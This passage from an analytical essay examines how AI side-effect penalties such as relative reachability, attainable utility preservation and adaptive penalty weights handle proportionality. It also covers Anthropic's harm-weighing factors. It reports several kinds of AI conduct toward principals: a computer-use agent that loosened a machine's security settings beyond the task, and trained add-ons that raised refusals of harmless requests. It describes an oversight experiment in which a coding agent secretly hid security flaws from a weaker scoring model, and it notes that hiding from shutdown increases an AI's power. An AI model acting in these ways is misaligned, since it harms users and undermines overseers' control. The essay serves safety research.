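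A model that ranks human control above its task still needs a way to compare side effects that don't threaten that control. For example, it may have permission to use two methods, one of which risks losing some old X-rays while the other delays tomorrow's operations.

### Written factors and judgment

Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, relies more on judgment. The constitution that it published for Claude in January 2026 does contain a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anybody to make weapons that could cause mass casualties. For most other requests, it asks Claude to weigh the possible harms against the benefits, and lists factors to consider. They include:

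- how likely the harm is
- how severe it would be, and whether anyone could reverse it
- how many people it would affect
- how much difference Claude's help would make
- whether Claude would cause the harm directly or only at a distance
- whether the people at risk have consented

Several of these closely resemble the standards that Cataldo found in the moral manuals, although his five did not include consent. The constitution also lists, in no particular order, things of value that a refusal might sacrifice, such as education and creative expression.

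A list like this makes explicit what a model should notice. Unlike a table of values, it can also cover cases that nobody foresaw. If a nurse asks which doses of a common painkiller are dangerous, the model can consider that the answer could help a suicidal person overdose, that nurses need to know it, and that it is in any pharmacology textbook.

The list does not specify how much each factor counts. Anthropic gives some guidance for extreme cases. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one in a million people asking would misuse them, and may help with others even if most people asking mean harm. Between these extremes, two careful readers of the constitution could agree that the nurse's question carries a small risk of grave harm and still disagree about whether to answer it. The officers in the experiment by Statman's team were in much the same position.

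Outsiders will also find it hard to check whether a model has weighed the factors properly. A critic can find the value that led to a bad verdict in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program and ask who chose it, or point to the priority she would move in a list. If a model trained on written factors refuses to answer the nurse, it may explain that the risk was too high, but the weight it gave the risk is not written down anywhere.

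Writing good factors is also not enough to make a model act on them. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) tested this on small models from several companies, though not on Claude. Claude wrote about 18,000 stories and conversations illustrating the principles in its constitution, and Lowet and Kurzeja used these to train small add-ons for the other models. The add-ons made the models behave better on a set of tests for misaligned behaviour. Putting a summary of the constitution in the models' instructions instead had no significant effect on those tests, though it helped somewhat in a different test that gave the models a chance to leak embarrassing information.

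The add-ons made the models more cautious in general. At the standard setting, the most effective versions increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. An operator can adjust an add-on's strength while the model is in use. Lowet and Kurzeja found that increasing it blocked more attempts at misuse but also more harmless requests. The operator therefore has to decide how many harmless requests the model may refuse for each harmful one it blocks, and the answer should presumably be different for a recipe website and a laboratory that works with viruses.

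## Can a side-effect penalty do without a judgment of proportion?

Anyone who gives a machine a table of values, a ranked list of norms or a set of written factors has to say what matters. The researchers who developed impact measures hoped to specify much less. If a penalty for changing the world worked without any information about what people value, a machine could avoid disproportionate side effects without anyone judging what is proportionate.

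### The formula

Most proposals fit a general form that Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans set out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*:

score = task reward − λ × distance from the baseline

The task reward is a number that the designer assigns for doing the job. The baseline is the state of the world that the formula compares the result with, usually what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The penalty weight, λ, sets how much task reward each unit of impact (distance from the baseline) cancels. If λ is 2, an action that earns 10 and has an impact of 3 scores 10 − (2 × 3) = 4. The system takes whichever action scores highest, and doing nothing normally scores 0.

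The two best-known ways to measure the distance are now several years old. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare what the system could still bring about after acting with what it could have brought about from the baseline. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss over all *N* possible states of the world:

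distance = (1/*N*) × sum over all states of max(reachability from the baseline − reachability now, 0)

The simplest version of the penalty counts a state as 1 if the system can reach it and 0 if it can't. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so it has a large impact. Another version gives less credit to states that take longer to reach, so breaking a vase has some impact even if the system could mend it.

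*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the system some auxiliary goals besides its task. For each goal, the system estimates how well it could do after the action and how well it could do after a pause instead. The penalty is the sum of these differences divided by a scaling factor. Gains count as well as losses, because a system that hides from the people trying to switch it off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

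### What happens to the four conditions

Neither team presented the formula as a version of double effect, but one can look in it for a counterpart to each of Mangan's conditions.

The first condition has no counterpart in the formula, which contains no list of forbidden acts, so a large enough reward can justify any act. Krakovna and colleagues considered absolute constraints but found them too inflexible. A rule never to make the starting state unreachable would stop a robot from making an omelette, however much its owner wanted one, because a broken egg can't be restored.

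The formula has no intention test either. It measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, whether the change was the system's goal, a means to it or neither. It counts eggs broken to make an omelette and a vase broken on the way across a room in the same total, though only the eggs are a means to the robot's goal. Krakovna and colleagues want the robot to break the eggs and spare the vase, and they rely on the penalty weight, λ, to separate the two cases. If the eggs and the vase each have an impact of 0.5, the omelette earns a reward of 50, and walking through the vase earns 1 more than walking round it, any λ between 2 and 100 gives the right behaviour.

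But it does so only because making the omelette earns so much more than taking the shortcut. If the robot could cross the room only by breaking the vase, and crossing earned 50, it would break the vase at any λ below 100. Likewise, a terror bomber and a tactical bomber who kill the same number of people for the same military gain would get the same score. A secular defender of double effect would require a stronger justification for the terror bombing, but the formula applies the same λ to both.

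A side-effect penalty can capture the duty to minimise harm without a judgment of proportion. When two actions earn the same reward, any penalty weight λ above zero favours the one with less impact, much as Aquinas's test favours a defender who uses no more force than she needs. If the robot loses no reward by walking round the vase, it will walk round, and nobody has to decide what the vase is worth.

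That leaves the proportionality condition. An action beats doing nothing if

task reward > λ × impact,

which has almost the same form as the rule used earlier to illustrate Quinn's view, benefit ≥ *k* × harm. So λ does the work of *k*. It is an exchange rate between getting the job done and leaving the world alone, and somebody has to choose it. In the earlier rule, though, a commander had already judged how bad each harm was, for example by counting a wounded civilian as half a death. A value-agnostic measure leaves that judgment out, so λ has to make up for its absence.

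Turner and colleagues suggest that λ expresses roughly how strongly the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong, rather than a value judgment. A careless designer should then use a high λ and a careful one a low λ. This is sensible, but two equally careful designers should surely choose different weights if one machine will work in an intensive care unit and the other in an empty warehouse. They are equally likely to have forgotten something, but what they forgot would matter more in the hospital.

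In practice, researchers have chosen λ by looking at the results. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 in each of their simulated rooms and kept the one that performed best. They measured performance with a second score, hidden from the system, that represented the designer's true preferences. This is a reasonable way to test whether any value of λ works, but someone must first write those preferences down.

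### Patient records and boxes

Suppose a hospital's AI system can take two actions. One erases patient records to free some storage, and the other moves boxes out of a corridor. Each earns a task reward of 10 and has an impact of 4.

| Penalty weight λ | Erase the records | Move the boxes | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

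Both actions score higher than doing nothing at λ = 2 and lower at λ = 3. No λ would make the system move the boxes but leave the records alone, because the formula uses only reward and impact, which are the same for both actions.

The reward doesn't show how grave the reason for acting is. A designer might assign 10 to freeing storage for the staff newsletter and 10 to clearing a corridor for the resuscitation team, just because she wants both jobs done. The scale is also arbitrary. Turner and colleagues proved that multiplying the task reward by a positive number doesn't change the best behaviour if the designer multiplies λ by the same number. But suppose nobody changes their mind about what records are worth, and a colleague starts marking jobs out of 100 instead of 10 but forgets to change λ from 3. Both actions will then score 88, and the system will erase the records.

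A good objection to the example as it stands is that the equal impacts are unrealistic. People can put boxes back, but they cannot restore erased records without a copy, and both teams designed their measures to detect such differences. The simplest version of relative reachability would give moving the boxes an impact of about zero.

The measure works less well if the second action crushes the empty boxes for recycling, because both actions are then irreversible and the measure depends on what share of states each one rules out. If the designer describes a record as either present or erased, erasing it puts half of all possible states out of reach, for an impact of 0.5. If she describes a box as standing in one of nine places or lying crushed, crushing it puts nine-tenths of them out of reach, for an impact of 0.9. Crushing a cardboard box therefore counts as worse than erasing a patient's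 record. She could fix this by describing the record in more detail, with a separate state for each thing it might contain, but her reason would be that records matter more than boxes.

The same measure also, oddly, does not grow in proportion to the number of losses. If a room holds a hundred vases, each either intact or broken, breaking one has an impact of 0.5 and breaking all hundred has an impact just short of 1. Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability partly so that breaking a hundred vases would count for more than breaking one, and it does, but less than twice as much.

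Lindner and colleagues give an example similar to the hospital's. An AI system runs a chemical plant, earns reward for production, and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction might produce a little waste, most of it toxic, while another produces more waste but only harmless gases such as oxygen. The penalty favours the toxic reaction. A high λ shuts the plant down, and a low one risks poisoning the neighbours. The penalty would also discourage the plant from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, because that changes the world too. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the measure needs some notion of whether an impact is good or bad.

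### What counts as doing nothing?

Researchers have had trouble choosing a baseline that gives acceptable results, even though the baseline looks like the most factual part of the formula. Comparing the world with its starting state makes the system responsible for everything that happens. In one simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry diner. The robot takes the dish off the belt because states with the sushi intact would become unreachable once the diner ate it.

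A baseline of complete inaction solves that problem, since the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it causes another. Suppose the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of the belt. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and so the robot collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

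Turner and colleagues therefore compared each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes any reason to undo the rescue. This comparison also removes good reasons to undo an action's effects. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. Wind will knock over a vase indoors unless the robot closes the door behind it. The robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty.

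Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. If a self-driving car on a winding road stopped steering, it would crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that with doing nothing as the baseline, the car would not be penalized for spilling coffee on the seats, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A designer could use "keep following the road" as the baseline instead, but she would choose it because she knows that crashes are bad.

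Any inaction baseline also penalizes harm that a system causes but not harm that it allows, a distinction whose moral importance has long been disputed. If a hospital system lets a patient bleed to death, the outcome is the same as if it had done nothing, so the penalty is zero. The penalty therefore covers only Foot's duty not to injure people, and the designer has to put the duty to help them into the task reward.

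### Objective, safe and useful

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thinks it is hard for an impact measure to be objective, safe and useful all at once, as people want it to be. Objective means that it doesn't depend on human values, safe means that it prevents every catastrophe, and useful means that the system can still do worthwhile work.

It is easy to design a penalty that is safe and doesn't depend on anyone's values. If the best possible reward is 1, a designer can apply a penalty of 2 to everything except doing nothing. The system will then do nothing, so it will cause no damage but will also be useless. To show how an objective measure might fail to be safe, Shah imagined that people had cared enormously about being better than machines at the board game Go. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, would then have been a catastrophe, despite having very little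 physical effect on the world. A measure that didn't take account of people's feelings about Go would either have allowed AlphaGo or have blocked countless harmless programs as well.

Alex Turner, who led the work on attainable utility preservation, replied that people's goals are not like that. A low-impact program could beat people at Go and still leave them able to beat it, if only by switching it off, whereas real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals. That seems right about most catastrophes but is less convincing about smaller wrongs. If an AI assistant opens a patient's file without needing to, every record is still intact and everyone can do what they could do before, but the patient has lost some privacy.

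Krakovna told AXRP in 2021 that she largely agreed with Shah. She mentioned an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which a robot would knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool as it moved along its path. People may mind only if the water is special in some way. She had doubts about this particular example.

Unlike Turner at first, Krakovna did not think much was lost if a measure had to draw on people's preferences. A designer can build preferences into the description of the world or give some states more weight than others. If the designer counted the loss of a patient's record a hundred times as heavily as the loss of a box, the formula would easily separate the two. Krakovna admitted that learning such weights might be no easier than teaching a machine human values in general. She hoped the penalty would still have an advantage, because people could inspect it separately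 from the rest of the reward and see what it discouraged.

Turner's original case for value-agnostic measures was practical. An impact measure is a safeguard in case an attempt to teach a machine human values goes wrong. If the measure relies on the same teaching, it will fail too. He also thought that if designers could reliably measure which changes were bad, they wouldn't need the safeguard, because they could simply tell the machine to avoid those changes.

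By 2020 Turner no longer endorsed the list of requirements in which he had made this case. His dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes avoiding side effects as a game between a person and an AI. The AI must start acting before the person tells it the real objective. It does best by maximising its average performance over a range of plausible objectives.

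This approach can distinguish erasing the records from crushing the boxes. Suppose the system assigns a one-in-five chance that people will later need whatever it destroys. If they do, losing the records subtracts 100 from its score and losing the boxes subtracts 1. With a task reward of 10, erasing the records scores 10 − 20 = −10 on average, while crushing the boxes scores 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. Turner's original worry has less force here, because the system needs only a rough idea of what people might want. But the result still depends on the two penalties and the probability, and the system needs a source for those numbers.

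### Random goals

The best evidence for Turner's early hopes comes from experiments in which nobody chose the auxiliary goals. They rest on the idea that a mess hinders almost any goal. Spilt paint interferes with every plan that needs a clean factory floor, so a robot that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals may also preserve its ability to do what its designer really wants.

Turner and colleagues tested this in five small simulated rooms. In one, a robot could reach its goal quickly by pushing a crate into a corner, where it would stay stuck, or more slowly by pushing it somewhere else. The method used thirty randomly generated goals by default, but as few as five were enough. Its best version gave the desired result in all five rooms, while relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed in two. Turner and colleagues attributed most of this difference to the baseline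 and to penalising gains as well as losses, and expected relative reachability to pass in all five rooms with the same choices. The penalty weight, λ, still had to be set carefully. Reaching the goal scored 1 − λ, so the robot never finished if λ was above 1.

A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, 2020). Coloured cells on a large grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The system earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. The researchers counted damage to green patterns as side effects, and the task reward didn't depend on green cells.

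The researchers used a single auxiliary goal. The system first moved at random for 100,000 steps, while a neural network learned to compress what the system saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number as large as possible, whatever it stood for. The system spent a million steps learning to pursue this goal, then trained on its real task with a penalty for changing its ability to pursue the auxiliary goal. The table compares the results with those of the same learning method without the penalty.

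| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | Higher | 28% as many |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
| Build grey patterns while new cells keep appearing | 11% higher | 39% as many |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% as many |

These results are impressive for a penalty that contained no information about green cells, but they varied a good deal. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings gave 98 per cent of the reward with just over half the side effects. When Turner and colleagues replaced the learned number with a random function of the screen, the penalty achieved little except in the task with new cells, where it cut side effects by about half. The system became more cautious at five times the default penalty weight and stopped moving at still higher weights.

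A cruder penalty applied to every cell that differed from the starting state. On two of the tasks, it prevented more side effects than the random goal did, but reduced the system's reward. When new cells kept appearing, the system usually earned no reward at all under this penalty.

The experiment shows that a penalty based on a random goal can protect something people care about without anyone naming it, but not that the penalty is sensitive to what people value. If the testers had valued the red cells, removing them would have been the side effect, and leaving the green ones alone would not have counted in the system's favor. The penalty helped because damaging green patterns also happened to change the system's ability to pursue its random goal. In a hospital, erasing one line of a database might barely change that ability, while moving a row of beds might change it a lot.

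Turner and colleagues expected something like this, and suggested that where a system can observe only part of the world, a few auxiliary goals somewhat relevant to the task would make it cautious. A designer could train a factory robot to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then penalise it for losing the ability to do any of these. For the hospital, she might add the goal of finding a patient's medical history. Erasing records would then carry a heavy penalty because she had thought of a reason to keep them.

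### A penalty only for catastrophes

Perhaps people should expect less of an impact measure. Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that a general preference for low impact might at least stop a system from turning everything into paperclips, even if it never learned exactly what people want. A penalty meant only to prevent catastrophes would not need to weigh records against boxes.

A simple calculation supports this reply. Suppose an ordinary action has an impact of 4, a catastrophe has an impact of 1,000,000, and either could earn a task reward of 10. Any λ between 0.00001 and 2.5 permits the ordinary action and blocks the catastrophe. A designer who set λ at 0.005 could be wrong by a factor of almost 500 in either direction and still get both cases right. She is in the same position as the officers who disagree about a raid that kills 50 people but agree about raids that kill 3 or 500.

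However, the argument assumes that catastrophes score far higher than ordinary actions. Lindner and colleagues doubt this for systems that can predict the distant effects of their actions. As in Filan's butterfly example, crossing a room might change next year's weather about as much as a deliberate hurricane would. If the ordinary action had an impact of 900,000, only a λ between 0.00001 and about 0.000011 would work. They cite Armstrong and a colleague's warning that the range of useful weights can be very small and hard to find safely. A designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it in steps might go straight from a system that does nothing to one that does something terrible.

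One possible remedy they describe is to compare probabilities instead of exact futures. Crossing a room changes next year's weather, but it hardly changes the chance of a hurricane in any particular city, whereas steering a hurricane towards a city changes that chance a great deal. Comparing probabilities would distinguish the two cases without any appeal to values, though they knew of no working version.

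Deciding what counts as a catastrophe also takes a value judgment. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define one by comparing three quantities, all of which measure how well things go by the designer's own preferences. The first, *V*, is how well things go with the AI system. The second, *B*, is how well they would go if nobody switched it on. The third, *O*, is the value of a simple course of events that has nothing to do with what the designer wants, such as a world in a random arrangement. The system's performance is catastrophic to degree η if

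*V* ≤ η × *O* + (1 − η) × *B*.

The degree to which a system is catastrophic, η, is roughly how much of what people have built up the system has undone. In the worked example, *B* is about 7.8 and *O* is 0, so a system is catastrophic to degree one half if it brings the value down to 3.9 or less. A robot that knocks over a vase brings the value only very slightly below *B*.

This counts against the idea that "catastrophe" is a value-neutral term, but it is a weaker objection to the reply itself. Marklund and colleagues illustrate the definition with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build cities out of blocks. Almost anyone who had spent years on a city would call it a catastrophe if a machine scrambled the blocks. A penalty that prevented this would rely on a value judgment, but one that hardly anyone disputes. The reply's main limitation is that it leaves out most of the side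 effects people worry about. For example, erasing the hospital's records scores 9.98 at λ = 0.005.

### Letting mistakes set the weight

Nobody has to fix λ in advance if the system can adjust it as it goes. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to AI agents built on language models. They replaced the auxiliary goals with a panel of overseers, which can be smaller models or any other source of scores. An action's penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a safe baseline action. After each action, the system updates the penalty weight:

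new λ = old λ + step size × (loss − target rate)

The loss is 1 if the action did something unacceptable and 0 otherwise. With a step size of 0.3 and a target rate of 5 per cent, each violation raises λ by 0.285 and each acceptable action lowers it by 0.015, so it takes nineteen acceptable actions to offset one violation. Overman and Bayati proved that, under certain assumptions, the long-run rate of violations cannot exceed the target.

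The test used 300 real software problems. For each one, a coding agent wrote three fixes of different thoroughness. Half the time, the agent had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. A weaker model scored the fixes in ten calls, with the most basic fix as the baseline.

| How the system chose a fix | Fixes with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most basic | 0% | 12.0% |
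| Target rate of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target rate of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, which improves on choosing λ by guesswork, but someone still has to choose the target. A company that raised it from 5 to 25 per cent would solve about a third more problems and introduce about four times as many security flaws. Whether that is worth it depends on what the software runs, such as a game or a hospital.

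The method also cannot distinguish between actions that the overseers score alike. Suppose the hospital's system uses it, that both actions still have a reward of 10 and an impact of 4, and that only erasing records counts as a violation. When λ is just below 2.5, the system will do either job. If it erases some records, λ rises to almost 2.8, and the system refuses the next nineteen jobs, whether they involve records or boxes. Then the cycle repeats. The system meets its target of one violation in twenty, but the controller has only adjusted how often it acts. To make it avoid erasing records in particular, the overseers would have to score that action very differently from doing nothing.

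In a second experiment, Overman and Bayati built values directly into the panel. A language model played text adventures under five overseers, each with a concern such as honesty, fairness or preventing harm. The loss counted violations, using a scheme in which people had labelled thirteen kinds of wrongdoing, including stealing and betrayal, so one betrayal counted the same as one theft. In one game, with a target violation rate of 10 per cent, the rate fell from 21.5 to 10.9 per cent, while the average reward fell only from 54 to 49.

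They say the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, since it controls only a long-run rate. It also learns from violations after they have happened, so it works only if the first few are survivable.

### Side effects on a computer

AI agents that operate computers now cause side effects outside simulated rooms. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent whose user wanted a single account with restricted access to a machine. The agent changed the security settings so that anyone could try passwords on any account, which made the whole machine easier to attack.

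A value-agnostic penalty would have trouble distinguishing the harmful edit from the correct one. The harmful edit may change no more text than the correct one. It puts no state out of reach, so relative reachability, which counts only losses, could give it an impact of zero. Attainable utility preservation also counts gains and might register that more people can now log in, but it would register the same change if the user had wanted to let them in.

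The agent's mistake does not fit the usual definition of a side effect either. The agent changed the settings deliberately because it had misread the task as requiring this, so in the language of double effect the change was a means. Jones and colleagues call such behaviour "unintended" because it departs from what the user intended, which they infer from the instruction, the context and ordinary security practice. Their definition also covers only unsafe actions. To apply it, a person or another model has to judge both what the user would have wanted and what is harmful.

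They found many such cases by rewording harmless instructions until an agent went wrong. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced, they brought out harmful behaviour from up to 72.5 per cent of their starting points for tasks involving the operating system. They were searching for failures, so this figure does not estimate how often agents cause harm in normal use. The cases show that a harmless instruction can look complete to the person who wrote it and still leave out what the agent must not disturb.

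If a penalty needs human values, the obvious source is human feedback, which Krakovna and colleagues had already suggested for weighting states. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests what designers would get from such feedback. It reports 1,130 comparisons between pairs of plans for an agent to repair damage. People rated each plan on eight qualities, including whether it avoided causing new harm, and said which plan they preferred. They tended to favour quick, narrowly targeted repairs over thorough ones. The importance of each quality also depended on the setting; for instance, respect for the user's own choices mattered more in cases about mental health support.

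Two people independently rated 130 of the pairs and agreed only slightly more often than chance (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Li and colleagues take this to mean that repairing harm involves trade-offs with no single correct answer, though some of the disagreement may come from careless rating. They still trained a model on the ratings and used it to choose between an agent's plans. People preferred the results to the unaided agent's by a margin equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. So feedback from people who disagree can still improve an agent's choices on average. For any particular repair, though, the designer has to decide whose ratings should count when one person wants the machine back in an hour and another wants every file checked first.
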